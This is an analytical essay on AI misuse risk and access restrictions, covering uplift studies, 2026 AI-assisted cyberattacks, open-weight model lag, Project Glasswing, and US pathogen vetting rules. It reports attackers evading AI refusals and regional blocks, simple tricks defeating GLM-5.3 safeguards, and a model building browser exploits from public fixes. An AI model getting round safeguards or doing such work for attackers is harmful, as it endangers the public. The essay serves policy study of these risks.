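Even a correct figure for uplift would not directly measure the increase in risk, because laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

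### Why the people in the middle matter most

Evaluators often test people who have a little training, because a complete beginner who gets help with the planning still fails at something else, and an expert could manage without help. Gupta and colleagues, for example, required at least one college course in a relevant subject for every scenario except the nuclear one, and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in that subject.

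Suppose an attack has three hands-on steps and two planning steps, all of which must succeed, and a model helps only with the planning. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances for the five steps.

| Attacker | Each hands-on step | Each planning step, without and with the model | Whole attack, without the model | Whole attack, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10% | 10%, then 90% | 0.001% | 0.08% |
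| Some training | 60% | 20%, then 90% | 0.9% | 17.5% |
| Expert | 90% | 90%, then 95% | 59% | 66% |

Access to the model makes a beginner 81 times as likely to succeed and a person with some training 20 times as likely, but the beginner still nearly always fails. In absolute terms, giving the model to one person with some training adds as much risk as giving it to about 200 beginners. Beginners can still account for most of the added risk if there are enough of them, and there are a great many. But their numbers drop quickly when a task takes months, because most people who can't do something give up.

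The results are less clear-cut than the table. In OpenAI's early trial, half the participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. The biologists gained 0.88 points out of ten in accuracy and the students 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also reports a substantial gain among biologists with doctorates on written tasks. Experts need less help with what they already know, but they can also ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer. A specialist working outside their speciality may belong in the middle group.

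*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the best trial on cyberattacks, run at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers set 157 people of different skill levels three simulated attacks and gave half of them AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical training. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. AI helped most at the beginning, where it gave novices enough skill or confidence to continue.

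These findings can be consistent if the effect of model access depends on how hard the task is. Beginners gain the most on easy tasks, because trained people can already do them. On hard tasks, beginners fail even with a model, so any gain goes to people who were already close to succeeding. Catastrophic attacks are presumably hard. However, the models in the RAND trial, which included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, are well behind those of December 2026, and each release changes which tasks are hard. On 1 December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about this in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

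### What attackers did in 2026

Trials use volunteers who don't want to hurt anyone. Records of real attacks do cover actual attackers, but they have no comparison group, so we can't use them to learn what the same attackers would have done without AI.

The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI for much of the routine work. Criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters broke into one software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic judges that individuals now sustain campaigns that would have taken a team of skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic chose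 its most notable cases, sees only its own users and sells safeguarded models as a remedy, but the cases fit the trials in that most of these attackers already had the idea and used the model for labour.

The same goes for a group in Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers on a guided rocket. They had the hardware and some expertise of their own. They test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and then asked Claude why.

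The biology cases also involved trained people. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes scientists who got around Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. In May, one asked for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. An automatic classifier flagged the request, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Anthropic banned the accounts as a precaution, but it remains unsure what the scientists wanted, because vaccine research can look much like weapons research.

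On 24 November, the UK's NCSC wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, but worked faster and more cheaply, using freely available attack software and either open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

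The rise in attacks was not detected right away. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in the coming months, but *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) still found no matching increase in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise to September. Anyone who plans to monitor for danger and restrict access when it appears, as the NTIA proposed, should expect a similar delay.

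Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has established how many, and a few attacks on widely used software can produce hundreds of reports. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek. This is the closest of these reports to evidence of catastrophic risk, but targeting a power company is far less serious than cutting off a country's power.

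Figures like these are good evidence about ordinary crime, which happens often enough to count. They suggest that AI has made attacks cheaper, that attackers use whatever model they can get, and that keeping Mythos from the public would have stopped few of the attacks the NCSC describes. They are much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. Thieves want money, so they have a reason not to wreck the banking system. Someone who wants mass death has a different motive, needs different skills, and won't show up in breach statistics while preparing.

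The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence. If the yearly chance were 10%, there would still be a 73% chance of three years without one. Three quiet years would let us rule out, with 95% confidence, only an average rate above about one catastrophe a year, and nobody thinks the rate is that high.

### Whom a restriction has to keep out

A restriction matters most if it keeps out people who intend harm, have enough skill to finish most of the job, and can't get the missing part from another model. In biology, that means people with some laboratory training, or scientists working outside their own field. They are also the most likely to apply for access and get it, since a programme for life scientists admits people for those skills. Reviewers therefore can't use skill to tell dangerous applicants from the rest and have to judge their intentions. Anthropic couldn't do that with confidence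 even for scientists whose requests it had read.

Excluding beginners reduces risk less per person, but there are far more of them, and safeguards on a public service can achieve much of the same reduction. In the RAND cyber trial, half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed them down but didn't reliably stop them. After the radiological result, Amazon retrained its model and updated its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model then fell below their thresholds. Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos models up to August except one attempt to copy a model's abilities. That's encouraging, but Fable had been on sale for only about two months, and the company can count only the misuse it detects.

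Safeguards vary a lot between models. *BioTIER* (2026) tested whether 52 models refuse dangerous biology requests without refusing harmless ones. No open-weight model performed nearly as well as the best closed ones, and most models answered every request in one of the dangerous categories. The researchers retested four frontier models in July, about two months after the first run. Three had moved markedly in the ranking as their developers changed the safeguards, so a public service can become safer or less safe within weeks.

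If unfiltered access tripled an attacker's chance of success and filters removed 80% of that gain, the filtered public version would multiply the chance by 1.4. Reserving the unfiltered version for approved users would prevent the rise from 1.4 to 3. Withdrawing the public version as well, as happened in June, would lower the multiplier only from 1.4 to 1, and only for attackers who have no open-weight model of similar strength. Filters work least well against attackers patient and competent enough to disguise their purpose and spread their requests over many sessions, as the Yemeni group did. Anthropic blocked many but not all of that group's requests, and by the time it banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran without Claude.

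## How long does a restriction hold, and what is the time used for?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was the first model that could build a sophisticated software attack from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, found strong abilities of the same kind in an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Zhipu had released the model in August for anyone to download. Anthropic's restriction had therefore kept that kind of ability from the general public for roughly four months.

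After that, attackers lose very little by being excluded, and the restriction no longer does much good in the break-even test. The four months may still have been worthwhile if defenders used them.

### Measuring the gap

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to count the days between the best open-weight model and the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

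The gap grows daily until somebody publishes better weights, and then it drops. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. That figure is more relevant than the 93 days to a company deciding whether to withhold a model, because the company wants to know how soon an open model will match its own. For the other major releases on Raschka's list since 2024, the lag at release ranged from 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1) to 175 (Ergo).

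The gap looks longer in cybersecurity. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the two strongest closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

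Epoch's estimate of six or seven months and Raschka's of three differ partly because Epoch measured about two months after GLM-5.3 came out, while Raschka measured one month after Kimi did. At release, GLM-5.3 was four or five months behind and Kimi was two. Epoch's estimate also predates the release of Kimi's weights, and early results from Kimi's developer suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at cyber work, so a cyber estimate made in December could well be shorter.

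The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026, shorter than its figure for cyber. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, and open-weight developers seem to benefit more from this. Breaking into a real company is more like a private test because nobody has published the answers, so the longer gap may be closer to what attackers experience.

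*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the gap separately for short and long tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, the best model it matched was nearly seven months older. AISI is less confident in the second result because it has fewer such simulations. In 2025 AISI measured gaps of six to ten months, so open models have been catching up in cyber. Over the same period, though, Epoch's average gap for general capabilities rose from three months to four.

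None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its figures to other subjects. The figures also count only from the day a company shows its model to customers or partners. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their staff had the ability for longer than these figures show.

Forecasts have underestimated how quickly other companies would catch up. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3, which is slightly weaker than Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, arrived about two and a half months later. That is only one company, but one is enough to undermine a restriction if it publishes the weights. In Anthropic's simulated attacks, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models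 with safeguards. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the finding is hardly surprising, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals anyway.

### Faster leaks

Attackers can get a restricted model's capabilities without waiting for an open model. The quickest way is for a hacker or an employee to steal the weights. Leicht points out in *Cut Off*, an essay on who will have access to frontier AI, that the risk of theft makes developers wary of where they host their models, because many countries outside the United States haven't begun to secure their data centres. Giving foreign partners access to a model over the internet is safer than putting a copy on their machines.

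A resold account gives the buyer less than stolen weights would, because the developer can still filter requests and close the account. But an approved account gives access to the version with fewer filters, and every approved organisation with dozens of users is a possible source of resold accounts.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, is slower and produces only an imperfect copy, but the copy belongs to whoever made it. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the frontier owe part of their success to distillation. If those reports are right, restricting who can use a model also lengthens the lag, because competitors have fewer accounts for collecting answers. The effect is probably modest for Mythos 5.2, since competitors can collect most of the same answers from the public Fable 5.2.

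### When two companies find the same kind of secret

Restricting access to one model does not prevent another model from making the same discoveries. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in internet cryptography. These weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, according to the two companies, have always existed, so any laboratory with a good enough model may find them.

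Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, within a few months of each other. It is unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses were exactly the same, and the companies are withholding the precise dates, so the discoveries could have been days or months apart. Either way, one company's silence could not have contained that kind of knowledge for long, because the other would still have had its own attack.

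A third laboratory of equal strength would have less than a 75% chance of making the same discovery. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating probabilities from very few trials, gives 75% after two successes in two attempts if nothing else is known, but a company that tried and failed would have had nothing to announce. Separate discovery was also easier for these two American companies, whose models are of similar strength, than it would be for a developer several months behind. The companies evidently don't count on their lead lasting, since their statement adds that "American labs are not the only research labs."

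In December, Anthropic withheld both the methods and the names of the algorithms, but it had published earlier findings in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic published them because neither affected any system in use.

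The December secrecy has a chance of working because defenders can move to newer standards, built on different mathematics, without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If open-weight models stay two to seven months behind, one as strong as the best released model of December will appear between February and July 2027. The models that made the discoveries are unreleased and presumably stronger, so matching them should take longer, by an unknown amount. Organisations that move more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI will have less time to spare.

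### What a delay is for

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that such delays are the most anyone can get. The first model to reach a given level of ability is so expensive that only a few companies can build it, but the cost of reaching that level then falls quickly. To keep the ability from spreading, a government would have to control more people and cheaper hardware over time, until the controls became intolerable. Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and she wants society to use it to become harder to harm.

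The prices AISI reports fit the argument. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents. The price of this easier work therefore fell by a factor of about 45, though DeepSeek's model did much worse on the long network attacks.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue for nonproliferation. Governments have largely kept weapons of mass destruction from terrorists by controlling the materials, such as enriched uranium. They see advanced AI chips as the nearest equivalent, so they want governments to know where each chip is and to stop smuggling. They also want developers to guard model weights much more closely and to build in safeguards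 against misuse. They argue that rival states could cooperate on this, since neither the United States nor China gains if terrorists can make a plague.

How long a restriction holds depends mainly on how long a dangerous ability stays expensive. Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model and who can run thousands of copies. They do little about models that people can already download, and they become less effective as a given task requires fewer chips. Based on the evidence from cyber, I doubt chip controls can keep any fixed level of ability restricted for years, but a few extra months seems realistic.

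Toner's argument also has a weak point, because it assumes that defenders can do something useful in the time available. A software company can repair a browser in weeks, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine can take years, and a six-month buffer would end before most of that work had started. For biological weapons, a short delay therefore adds less safety than it does for cyberattacks, and the argument for never publishing the weights of a dangerous model is stronger.

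### What Project Glasswing repaired

Glasswing put the idea of a buffer into practice by giving defenders Mythos Preview first. When Anthropic reported the first 10,000 serious flaws on 22 May, it wrote that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now limited progress, rather than finding them. In August, the industry was still calling for urgency in a letter that described a "defenders' window" that could make the digital world much safer (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

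Nobody has published how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners repaired. The only running count covers open-source software, whose flaws Anthropic reports to the volunteers and companies that maintain it. On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard, quoted on a mailing list at Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 repaired, or 6%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives totals of 26,153 findings and 202 repairs by early September. By early November there were 217 repairs and 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 15 new repairs in about two months.

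The recorded repairs cover 3% of the public findings and 0.6% of all findings. Most of the rest had not come close to a full review. Maintainers are short of time, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Some reports were also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool used by a vast number of programs, judged that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities.

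The count from VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, probably makes Glasswing look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German review of the same figures, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the count doesn't change. Maintainers also sometimes ship repairs without announcing them. *AI Found 10,000 Flaws. Can You Patch Them?*, a blog post and not a strong source, reports that one version of Mozilla's Firefox browser shipped with 271 security fixes, compared with about 25 normally. If this is right, that one release contained more repairs than the open-source record shows for seven months.

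The share of flaws repaired could therefore be anything from a few percent to well over half, depending on the partner. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because repair is the programme's whole justification. Anthropic could narrow the gap by publishing its partners' totals without naming the flaws.

A repair also protects nobody until users install it, and publishing one can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this at Epoch AI with GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the new version reaches users. The researchers gave the model those changes and up to 48 hours to build an attack on the version people were still using. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The attacks would have exposed files on the computer of anyone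 who opened the attacker's web page, even if they clicked on nothing.

The setup and earlier experiments had cost over $100,000, and a similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no working attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Even so, the experiment is a reason for defenders to make most of their repairs before the restriction ends. Publishing a repair is fairly safe while only approved defenders have such a model, but once attackers have one too, they can try to turn each repair into an attack before users install the update.

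### A six-month lead, used well and badly

Suppose, for illustration, that a restricted model can find 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and that attackers get an equally good model after six months. By then, defenders have repaired 60% of the flaws in one case and 10% in the other. Suppose also that the flaws are equally dangerous, that defenders choose which ones to repair at random, and that they repair none after the six months.

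| Outcome (illustrative) | 60% repaired | 10% repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws left for attackers | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Chance that a target with one flaw is still open | 40% | 90% |
| Chance that a target with five flaws is still open | 92% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that an attack needing two particular flaws still works | 16% | 81% |
| Reduction in harm over two years | 70% | 32.5% |
| Reduction in harm over ten years | 62% | 14.5% |

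The last two rows are based on the assumption that harm is proportional to the number of open flaws and the number of months attackers can use them. They compare the restriction with a world in which attackers had the model from the first day and nobody repaired any flaws. Six months of delay with no repairs would reduce harm by 25% over two years and 5% over ten. Most of the two-year benefit therefore comes from postponement and fades if 10% of the flaws are repaired, but most of it lasts if 60% are.

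In the third row, a target with five flaws remains open 92% of the time even though defenders have repaired most flaws, because an attacker needs only one way in. Repairs help much more against attacks that need several flaws at once, like the recent ones on Firefox. Real defenders would also do better than chance by starting with the flaws that expose the most people.

The comparison overstates the restriction's benefit, because if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, defenders would have had it too, and some would have made repairs. The restriction should be judged by how many more repairs defenders make with a head start on attackers than they would have made if both had gained access at the same time.

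Events since August don't settle that. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had changed. A wave of critical flaws, nicknamed Black October, followed that claim. Lambert largely stands by it but is now nervous about it, and says that "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly period of forced repairs. His evidence is also hard to interpret because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent four months working with Mythos. A mild autumn could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that this head start worked, while a bad one could mean that four months was too short.

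### Defenders who are not on the list

A programme that gives defenders a head start has to choose which defenders to include. Leicht complains that the first list included only a few American corporations, and that start-ups and allied governments learned from the announcement that they had been left out. He expects this kind of selective access to become normal, with security agencies getting a new model first, then trusted American firms, then foreign firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get a limited product some months later. Shortages of computing power would make the problem worse, since each additional customer uses chips that are in demand elsewhere.

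In the illustrative example, suppose that approved defenders are responsible for half of the 10,000 flaws and repair 60% of those, while other defenders repair none. The overall share repaired falls to 30%, and attackers will concentrate on the untouched half.

The usual reply is that repairs reach more people than access does. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital in Kenya that installs the update is safer too. This is why Anthropic favoured organisations whose software many others depend on. The reply is a good one for shared software, but such repairs don't help with a program that a ministry commissioned for its own use, or with a badly configured network, which only the owner or an attacker is likely to examine. By June the members came from more than 15 countries, but most of the world still relies on updates from elsewhere.

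Leicht also doubts that everyone with early access would use it to fix flaws. An intelligence agency that learns which flaws a new model can find may prefer to exploit them against its adversaries before anyone fixes them. The delay would then leave ordinary users exposed for longer.

Open-weight models let unlisted defenders do the work themselves. Zhipu, which was not part of Glasswing, reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Fasano and his co-workers at Anthropic accept that the model can help defenders as well as attackers. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes that the argument over who should have Mythos no longer matters much. That is fair for Mythos Preview, whose abilities are now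 close to public, but less so for later models, because each one starts another buffer, and a power company that missed the first can still apply for access during the next.

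## What did restricting access to dangerous pathogens achieve?

US officials have been deciding who may handle dangerous pathogens since the 1990s, much longer than any company has been deciding who may use a frontier AI model. US law allows only registered laboratories and approved people to hold certain pathogens and toxins, called select agents. These include anthrax, plague, Ebola virus and the poison ricin, along with some diseases of animals and crops. Every year the officials publish how many people they approved, how many they turned away and what went wrong in the laboratories. AI companies have nothing comparable yet, so these reports are useful for studying the effects of limiting access to approved people, though the figures are harder to interpret than they look.

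### From a plague order to an approved list

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with some training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. No law stopped him, but the supplier required customers to run an established laboratory, so Harris faxed it a false letterhead with his home address. It approved the account and shipped the vials four days after he phoned in the order.

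Harris gave himself away by calling the supplier to complain that the vials hadn't arrived. The staff became suspicious when he described the experiments he had in mind, and they told the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, because possessing plague bacteria was not itself a crime.

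Morse (2015) tells this story in *Pathogen Security*, a review of the rules that followed. He worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the first of those rules, so he isn't a neutral observer. That rule took effect in April 1997 and required anyone who shipped or received any of 42 agents to register with the CDC first. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it didn't have to report having it.

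The gap mattered in autumn 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and politicians. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that held the Ames strain, the type in the letters, but the CDC could name only those that had sent or received anthrax since April 1997.

Congress then passed the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, which made possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The act also barred eight categories of people from access to select agents. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 required laboratories to register the agents they held as well as those they shipped, introduced FBI checks on staff, and gave officials the power to inspect laboratories.

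The rules at first treated every agent on the list alike, and scientists complained that this made it needlessly hard to work with the less dangerous ones. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter rules for the most dangerous agents, which were called Tier 1. A federal panel chose 13 agents for this class, including anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox, and the extra rules came in 2012, seventeen years after Harris placed his order.

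### What the vetting consists of

A laboratory that wants to hold a select agent applies to the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together. The application lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the laboratory normally has to renew every three years. Approval can take far longer than the two days Anthropic aims for with its lowest tier of cyber access. One of the seven institutions approved in 2024 had applied in 2019.

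The FBI checks each person on the application. The laboratory sends in names and identifying details such as fingerprints, and the FBI searches its records for anything that puts the person in one of the eight barred categories. These cover people who:

- are under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- have a conviction for such a crime
- are fugitives from justice
- use illegal drugs
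- are in the country unlawfully
- have a court finding of mental incapacity or a past committal to a mental institution
- are citizens of a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents
- have a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces

The government can also refuse someone whom a police or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. An approval lasts three years.

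This check only searches records, so it can find a conviction but not a grievance. For Tier 1 agents, the institution must also assess whether a person is suitable before granting access, and keep assessing them afterwards. Whether such assessments can predict what someone will do is a separate question. The institution must also brief its staff every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, put three physical barriers around the agent, install an intrusion alarm and limit who can enter outside working hours. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions held at least one Tier 1 agent.

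US law bars citizens of a few listed countries from access to anthrax, but most foreign scientists can work with it if they pass an FBI check. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was much broader because it made no exceptions for foreigners.

### The man the list would have included

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, sent the anthrax letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so he was never tried. In 2011 a National Academies committee that reviewed the science behind the case found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from a flask Ivins was responsible for, but was weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish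 where the spores came from.

If the FBI was right, Ivins mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people. He worked with anthrax legally, so any list of approved users would have included him, and as far as is publicly known, he fell into none of the eight barred categories at the time. The two laws that Congress passed within nine months of the attack would not have stopped him, though they would probably have stopped someone like Harris.

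Even if the FBI had the wrong man, the attacker probably had some connection to a laboratory, because Ames was a strain that laboratories kept for research. Morse writes that the spores "presumably came from a federal laboratory", although the National Academies' doubts apply to that claim too. The letters are therefore fairly good evidence that insiders can be dangerous, but there has been only one such attack, so they are poor evidence of how often insiders are dangerous.

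The rules were slow to address the risk from trusted staff. The measures of 1997, 2001 and 2002 were mostly suited to stopping outsiders who posed as insiders, as Harris had. The Army introduced a stricter programme for its own laboratories because of what the FBI's investigation had found, but other laboratories did not have to address the risk from trusted staff until 2012.

### More vetting, and more people to vet

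Federal spending on biodefence rose steeply after the anthrax letters, paying for new laboratories and staff. By 2008 about 14,000 people had approval to handle select agents. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, said this growth had raised the risk. If the letters came from inside a laboratory, the government had responded by giving thousands more people the access needed to carry out a similar attack.

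The researchers were working on vaccines and treatments, which would reduce the harm from any attack and from natural outbreaks. That benefit is the obvious reply to Ebright, but it doesn't contradict him, because giving more people access to anthrax can raise both the chance of a vaccine and the chance of an attack. Nobody has good enough numbers to say which effect was larger.

Restricting access can mean vetting people, which is supposed to lower the average danger per person, or reducing the number of people with access. If that number doubles, vetting has to halve the average danger per person to keep the total the same.

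By refusing people, the FBI's record check probably reduces the total risk by much less than half. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a court finding of mental incapacity. Four appealed and lost. For their exclusion to halve the risk, the 18 would have to be, on average, about 234 times as dangerous as the people who were approved. Danger may well be that concentrated in a few people, but unlawful immigration status or a past conviction probably doesn't identify them.

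This calculation somewhat understates the check's effect. Many of the approvals were renewals for people who had passed before, so the share of new applicants refused is higher than one in 235. Some people who expect to fail presumably never apply, and a laboratory has little reason to put forward somebody it already distrusts. In a survey that Morse cites, scientists rated the check the most effective part of the rules, but they had little way of knowing, because no one has records of the people it deterred.

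The approved group has since shrunk by about a third, from 13,171 people at the end of 2012, according to Morse, to 8,902 at the end of 2024. If the average danger per person stayed the same, the risk from insiders would have fallen by about a third as well. The rule-makers don't seem to have planned this reduction. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registrations, and the three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. If most of the people who left had already stopped working with select agents, the risk fell by less than a third.

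The trend also depends on whether one counts institutions or people. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of institutions fell from 244 to 230, while the number of approved people rose from 8,121 (the Federal Select Agent Program's figure) to 8,902. The average number of approved people per institution therefore rose from 33 to 39.

### Did the rules prevent anything?

Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories and shippers sent the government 727 reports of a possible theft, loss or release. Of these, 639 were releases, 88 were losses and none was a theft. There were 3,412 transfers in those years, and investigators confirmed only one loss, a fungus that disappeared during shipment. The FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it.

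The Federal Select Agent Program's annual reports continue the series from 2015. A loss is a failure to account for an agent. A release occurs when a worker is exposed to an agent or an agent escapes past the first barrier, for example when someone pricks a finger with a contaminated needle or spills a sample outside a safety cabinet.

| Report for | Registered institutions | Releases reported | Losses reported | People barred |
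|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 291 | 233 | 12 | 16 |
| 2016 | 276 | 196 | 9 | 10 |
| 2017 | 263 | 237 | 9 | 17 |
| 2018 | 253 | 193 | 8 | 24 |
| 2019 | 247 | 219 | 13 | 27 |
| 2020 | 244 | 158 | 13 | 12 |
| 2021 | 233 | 177 | 8 | 22 |
| 2022 | 234 | 170 | 6 | 16 |
| 2023 | 226 | 215 | 8 | 17 |
| 2024 | 230 | 273 | 9 | 18 |

Nobody reported a theft in any of these years. Almost all of the losses were record-keeping mistakes. Of the nine losses in 2024, eight were mistakes of this kind, and in the other case the institution found the missing agent. The releases made two workers ill, one in 2020 and one in 2023, and neither infected anyone else.

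The table, however, shows releases rising from 0.8 per registered institution in 2015 to 1.2 in 2024. Alone, this might suggest that the laboratories had become more careless, or that having fewer of them didn't help.

Most reports of releases come from institutions that aren't registered with the Federal Select Agent Program. Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories also have to report if they open a patient's sample and discover that it contains a select agent. In the program's report for 2019, 92 releases came from registered institutions and 127 from unregistered ones. In 2024 the figures were 83 and 190, so the whole increase came from unregistered institutions.

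Most of the people known to have been exposed had also never been approved to handle the pathogens. In 2024, 945 people received medical follow-up after a release, and 876 of them worked in unregistered laboratories. Approved staff know they are handling plague and wear protective equipment, but a hospital technician may find out only after the culture has grown. This evidence concerns accidents rather than attacks.

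Changes in reporting also make the numbers hard to compare. A laboratory that reports every spill looks worse than one that reports none. Of the 233 releases in the table for 2015, 32 turned out not to meet the definition. The pandemic probably contributed to the low figure for 2020, when most inspections were remote and many laboratories presumably did less work.

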